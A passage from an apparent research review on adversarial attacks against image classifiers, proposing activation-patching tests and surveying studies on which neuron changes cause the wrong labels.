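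The components depended mainly on the target class. Attacks that made ResNet50 classify images of vehicles, animals and fruit as taxis shared two large groups of similar directions. A picture of an orange presumably activates a taxi direction very little, so the attack may well introduce a feature that was absent. But a direction spans many channels, and some of those will already be active for other reasons.

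## Which activation changes cause the wrong label?

Mikriukov and colleagues added their components to a clean image's activations and measured how the class probabilities changed. Most of the other evidence so far comes from recording activations, which can show that a unit changed but not whether the change affected the label.

A large activation change can have no effect on the label because a later ReLU blocks it. Suppose a unit rises by 5 and raises a later unit's pre-activation from −8 to −3. The later unit still outputs zero, so the change has no effect through that unit. Max pooling can also discard a change, especially in a network like the small digit classifier that Cantareira and colleagues examined, where only the peak of each channel in the last convolutional layer reaches the class scores. Changes that get through can still cancel each other, as in some of the earlier examples.

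### The decisive test

To find which changes cause the error, an experimenter has to undo some of them and check the effect on the network's output. The usual method is activation patching. The experimenter runs the network on one image and stores its activations, then runs it on a second image, replaces chosen activations with the stored ones, and recomputes everything that depends on them.

The decisive test would be to sort a layer's units by whether an adversarial image switched them on, left them on or switched them off, and then change one group at a time.

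| Starting run | Change | What a different label would show |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | Set the switched-on units back to zero | The error depends on the switched-on units |
| Adversarial | Return the units that stayed on to their clean values | The error depends on changes in units that stayed on |
| Clean | Give the switched-on units their adversarial values | Switching these units on is enough to cause an error |
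| Clean | Give the units that stayed on their adversarial values | Changing the strength of active units is enough |

The switched-off units need to be tested in the same way. Each of the three groups can have either clean or adversarial activations, which gives eight combinations. If no connection bypasses the layer, two of these are the original runs, so six patched runs per image would cover the rest.

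The two directions can give different results. If either group can cause the error alone, restoring only one at a time won't bring back the right label, so neither will seem to matter. Inserting each group into the clean run would show that both do.

The label alone is a coarse measure, so researchers usually also report how much of the score change a patch undoes. In terms of the margin $m$ (the wrong class's logit minus the true class's),

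$$\text{patch effect} = \frac{m_{\text{adv}} - m_{\text{patched}}}{m_{\text{adv}} - m_{\text{clean}}}$$

An effect of 1 means that the patch restored the clean margin, and 0 means that it did nothing. The true class overtakes the wrong one again only if the patch effect exceeds

$$\frac{m_{\text{adv}}}{m_{\text{adv}} - m_{\text{clean}}}$$

In the earlier worked example, this threshold was 0.35, so undoing the change to unit C (0.30) left the wrong label in place, while undoing the changes to A and B (0.55) removed it.

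The threshold depends heavily on when the attack stops. If it stops just after the label flips, $m_{\text{adv}}$ is close to zero, and almost any patch that lowers the margin restores the right label. If it continues until the margin has gone from −10 to +10, a patch has to undo half of that change. The test should therefore use both kinds of attack, or it may only measure how far the attack moved the margin.

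This test also needs a control, because restoring any large enough group of units moves the network back towards its clean state. The control should use random groups that match the tested group in both the number of units and the total size of the change. Matching only the number isn't enough, because attacks can concentrate their changes in very few units. *NAT* (Nakka and Alahi, 2025) examined an existing attack that tries to push all of VGG16's activations at one middle layer away from their clean values. One channel changed greatly and a handful changed moderately, while about 424 of the 512 (83%) were largely unaffected. A random group of 20 channels would include about 17 of the largely unaffected ones, so restoring it would undo very little of the change.

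Patching can also put a layer in a state that no real image produces. According to *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score text, *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) showed that some large patch effects are spurious because the patch activates parts of the network that ordinary inputs never reach. The library flags patched activations that are unusually far from those in normal runs, and treats them as suspect if they also produce at least 10% of the original difference in output. This problem is much smaller in the penultimate layer because only a weighted sum follows it, so an unusual combination of activations can't activate unexpected parts of the network.

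*Aggregate accuracy conceals concentrated temporal vulnerability in a spiking speech classifier* (2026), which used patching on a speech network, describes the limits of what a successful patch shows. If restoring a layer's output restores the label, the clean state there is sufficient to correct the error, but the layer may not be uniquely necessary, and the error may have begun earlier. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends combining patching with ablation (removing units altogether), patches to unrelated units, and tests on new examples.

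### Restoring one channel at a time

Rathi and Yu ran something close to the first half of the test in *What Can Activation Patching Tell Us About Adversarial Examples?*, a student project for a Stanford course. In their main experiment, they attacked GoogLeNet on 256 ImageNet photographs with ten steps of PGD towards randomly chosen labels, which reduced its accuracy from 74.22% to 0%. They then restored the convolutional channels to their clean values one by one.

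For each image, one channel stood out. In the example they plot, restoring the best channel had a patch effect of 0.208, while the average over all channels was 0.002. Across all images, the best channel's effect was about 0.20 above the average. (They also report that the best effect was significantly above zero, but this says little, because the largest of thousands of effects would usually be positive even if they were all noise.)

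Rathi and Yu conclude that the error is localised in a single channel or a small circuit. But an effect of 0.2 means that restoring a channel reverses a fifth of the score change. That puts the true class back ahead only if the wrong class's lead on the adversarial image is less than a quarter of the true class's lead on the clean image. In the attacks they illustrate, the network was more than 99.9% confident in the wrong label. They don't report how often restoring a single channel corrected the label.

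They also searched for circuits, groups of connected channels that work together. Most had two or three channels, and the largest had eleven. Restoring a circuit had an average effect of 0.261. In one case, it was enough to change the label from "ox" back to "wooden spoon" with 99.83% confidence, but again they give no overall rate for how often this happens.

The important channel depended on both the photograph and the target label:

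| Images | Different top channels among 256 attacks |
|---|---|
| Different photographs, random targets | 184 |
| One photograph, 256 targets | 54 |
| 256 photographs, one target | 87 |

So no single channel in GoogLeNet accounts for all adversarial errors, as one would expect if an attack has to weaken the evidence for one particular class and strengthen the evidence for another.

In a separate experiment, Rathi and Yu slightly altered each attacked image until the activations of its most important channel were close to their clean values. GoogLeNet then classified 21.86% of the images correctly. Changing the image also changes other channels, so this figure is not a recovery rate from patching. Rathi and Yu did not compare these changes with equally large ones aimed at a random channel, and some adversarial images may lose their effect under almost any further change.

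The project doesn't separate inactive units from active ones, because restoring a channel resets all its positions at once, whether they switched on, switched off or only changed strength.

### Inserting attacked channels into a clean run

Coppola and Lee (2024), in *Investigating and Unmasking Feature-Level Vulnerabilities of CNNs to Adversarial Perturbations*, worked in the opposite direction. They ran a network only on clean images that it classified correctly, replaced some of the first layer's channels with their adversarial versions, and then ran the remaining layers.

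Coppola and Lee's ResNet-20 for CIFAR-10 has 16 channels in its first layer. Under Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, inserting a single attacked channel lowered accuracy by up to 19%. They then tried all 560 combinations of three channels. Most had only small effects, but the worst lowered accuracy by 98%. In a larger network with 32 first-layer channels, trained on ten ImageNet classes, some combinations of four channels more than halved accuracy. In a simple network that distinguishes 3s from 7s, accuracy didn't drop seriously until almost half of the 16 channels were attacked.

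This is strong evidence that a small part of the attacked first layer can be enough to cause an error. The random combinations control for the number of channels, but not for how much each one changed. Coppola and Lee found that the channels with the largest effects tended to have filters with larger weights, which amplify any disturbance, so the worst three may matter because they carry most of the perturbation. Any wrong label counted as an error, so the patched network may not have made the same mistake as the attacked one.

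The type of attack made a large difference. With the Carlini-Wagner attack and with HopSkipJump, which uses only the network's outputs, accuracy collapsed only when nearly all the channels were attacked. These attacks search for small perturbations, so the altered image probably lies just past the boundary between two classes, and omitting even part of the change moves it back across. The ranking of the channel combinations by their effect on the logits was still very similar for all three attacks.

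Coppola and Lee's results can be reconciled with those of Rathi and Yu, who found that 254 of their 256 most important channels were in layer 32 or later, because an early layer can have a large effect even if each of its channels has a small one. Rathi and Yu infer that GoogLeNet processes clean and attacked images similarly in its early layers. But restoring one of GoogLeNet's 64 first-layer channels leaves the perturbation in the other 63, which may be more than enough to cause the error. Restoring all 64 would correct the error completely, since the rest of the network would then receive exactly what it receives from the clean image.

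Coppola and Lee also don't separate the changes by whether units were on or off. Each inserted channel includes every kind of change.

### Silencing chosen units

Masking is a cruder intervention that sets units to zero. If the attack switched a unit on, its clean value was already zero, so masking it is the same as restoring it. But masking a unit that was already on removes its ordinary contribution as well as the adversarial change.

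Xu and colleagues masked ten channels in the last block of ResNet-152, chosen because they were sensitive to attacks and matched recognisable concepts. They compared these with ten random channels. The table gives accuracy on clean images and under PGD with increasing numbers of steps.

| Masked channels | Clean | 10 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 41.7% | 31.0% | 18.8% | 15.7% |
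| Ten random | 77.0% | 40.5% | 28.7% | 18.3% | 14.3% |
| Ten sensitive | 75.9% | 60.1% | 51.5% | 39.7% | 33.6% |

Masking the sensitive channels raised accuracy under attack by about 18 to 21 percentage points and lowered accuracy on clean images by 2.3 points. Random masking did not help. The sensitive channels evidently contribute to many of these errors, but a 100-step attack still fooled the masked network on two thirds of the images, so the attack can succeed without them.

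Xu and colleagues call these results preliminary, and they don't specify whether they recomputed the attack for each masked network. If they did, the attacker could have used other channels in place of the masked ones. Their sensitivity measure also doesn't distinguish switched-on units from those already active, so the results don't show that masking switched-on units caused the improvement.

Kulkarni and Weng masked far more of the network. Their defence runs the network once to get a predicted class, then runs it again with only the channels most important to that class. For CIFAR-10, they kept 50 of the 512 or 640 channels in the penultimate layer. The defence needs no retraining, unlike the channel suppression described earlier, but the networks had already been trained on adversarial images.

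With one WideResNet, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 56.17% to 59.61%. Kulkarni and Weng then used a tougher set of nine attacks, some of which aimed to make the first guess wrong, and counted an image as correct only if it was classified correctly under all nine. By this measure, accuracy rose from 56.12% to 57.88%. Keeping 50 random channels for each class gave 56.15%, so the choice of channels mattered.

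The gain could be small even if the discarded channels contribute substantially to adversarial errors, because the defence depends on its first guess. If that guess is wrong, the defence keeps the wrong class's channels and may discard the ones that could correct the mistake. Kulkarni and Weng add random noise to the image before the first guess to make the guess harder to manipulate. Without this noise, the gain under the tougher set of attacks disappeared.

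With random masks that kept only 50 channels for each class, clean accuracy was 85.33%, compared with 85.36% for the full network. When many different parts of a layer can support the same label, restoring one group and finding no effect is weak evidence that the group played no part.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2021) observed in *Fight Perturbations with Perturbations* that almost all attacks suppress neurons with a large influence on correct classification and enhance neurons with a small influence. Their defence adds a second perturbation to the image, intended to reverse these changes. However, the second perturbation acts on both groups at once, and the neurons with a small influence may already have been active before the attack.

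### Removing weak activations

JumpReLU offers an indirect test of whether weakly active units matter. Erichson, Yao and Mahoney (2019), in *JumpReLU*, replaced the ReLUs in trained networks with a function that stays at zero until the pre-activation exceeds a threshold $\kappa$:

$$J(z) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } z \le \kappa \\ z & \text{if } z > \kappa \end{cases}$$

With $\kappa = 0.07$, a unit that an attack would otherwise raise from 0 to 0.05 stays at zero. If adversarial errors depended on many units that barely switch on, this should prevent those errors.

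Erichson and colleagues tested the change in two ways. They first attacked the original ReLU network with PGD and ran the JumpReLU version on the resulting images. Then they attacked the JumpReLU version directly. Each cell gives accuracy with ReLU, then with JumpReLU.

| Network | $\kappa$ | Clean images | PGD images made for ReLU | PGD against each version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit classifier | 1.0 | 99.55% → 99.53% | 66.69% → 91.65% | 66.69% → 83.21% |
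| Small CIFAR-10 network | 0.4 | 89.46% → 87.52% | 6.38% → 45.75% | 6.38% → 18.56% |
| WideResNet | 0.07 | 94.31% → 92.58% | 0% → 0.39% | 0.37% → 0.95% |
| WideResNet trained on attacked images | 0.07 | 93.72% → 93.01% | 60.43% → 70.25% | 60.43% → 67.89% |

The column with images made for ReLU is the most relevant, because the images stay the same and only the network changes. Removing weak activations corrected many errors in the small CIFAR-10 network. It corrected almost none in the ordinary WideResNet, so PGD's errors there can't depend mainly on activations below 0.07. The thresholds may partly explain this difference, since the small network's threshold of 0.4 removes much more than the WideResNet's 0.07 unless the small network's activations are also much larger.

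However, JumpReLU doesn't isolate switched-on units, because it also sets to zero units that were weakly active on the clean image and makes some changes larger. For example, when a unit's input rises from 0.06 to 0.08, its output rises by 0.02 with a ReLU but by 0.08 with a JumpReLU whose threshold lies between those two values.

The gains against other attacks are hard to interpret. DeepFool needed a perturbation about ten times as large to fool the ordinary WideResNet when the network used JumpReLUs (14.3% of the image's size, up from 1.4%), but the stronger trust-region attack needed only 1.9%, up from 1.3%. The gradient is 0 just below $\kappa$ and 1 just above it, so it doesn't reflect the jump in the neuron's output at $\kappa$. DeepFool uses the gradient to estimate where the label will change, so it probably needed much of the extra perturbation because it changed the image in poor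 directions.

An attacker could get around the jump by computing the gradient as if the network still had ordinary ReLUs. Erichson and colleagues' experiments suggest that this would work. When they ran PGD for many steps, images made for networks with a low threshold also fooled networks with a higher one, but not the other way round. No one appears to have independently tested the defense with an attack tailored to it, and the existing results give little reason to expect the larger gains to persist under such an attack.

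Sooksatra, Hamerly and Rivas (2023), in *Is ReLU Adversarially Robust?*, made the opposite change and limited strong activations:

$$a = \max(0, \min(z, \beta))$$

They trained small digit classifiers with this function. With a cap of $\beta = 0.01$, accuracy under PGD rose from 9.47% to 89.61%, while clean accuracy fell from 98.49% to 97.88%. PGD may have failed more often because units at their cap, like units at zero, pass no gradient, and not because attacks work by making active units fire harder. The Carlini-Wagner attack, which had no size limit in this test, still reduced accuracy to 8.07%. The networks also learned different weights under the cap, so we can't tell from this result which activations caused the original network's errors.

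### Has anyone run the decisive test?

One way to test which activation changes cause the wrong label is to copy activations between the network's runs on the clean and attacked images, separately for units the attack switched on and units that stayed on. No published study appears to have done this in both directions, with matched random groups of units for comparison, for small perturbations of a convolutional classifier's input.

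*Why Adversarial Training of ReLU Networks Is Difficult?* (2022) reports a related intervention. While generating perturbations for sixteen networks, the researchers forced every ReLU to keep its on/off state from the clean image. They were checking a theorem about training and didn't measure which changes restore a label. Fixing the states also differs from restoring activations because it can produce the impossible state described earlier, in which a ReLU is on despite a negative pre-activation.

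Rao and colleagues came closer to isolating the units that cause the wrong label. For each class, they identified gates that were usually open on attacked images but not on the originals, and generated pictures that would open those gates. They did the same for gates that were open on both. In a network trained on PGD images, the pictures for the shared gates somewhat resembled the class. These pictures help describe what opens a gate, but one would have to close the gates during an attack to learn whether the error depends on them.

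More recent work on circuits has mostly not studied faint perturbations. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) traces the connections that vision transformers use to recognise a class, and finds circuits behind typographic attacks on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. These attacks add a misleading written word to the picture. Because the word is visible and has a readable meaning, the circuits it activates may have little in common with those behind a faint perturbation.

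The test would take little compute in VGG-16's penultimate layer, where many units are exactly zero. One could calculate all six patched results for an image from the stored activations and final weights, without running the network again. Earlier layers would require running the network with patched activations, but only six times per image and layer, plus the random controls. Rathi and Yu, by comparison, ran GoogLeNet once for every channel.
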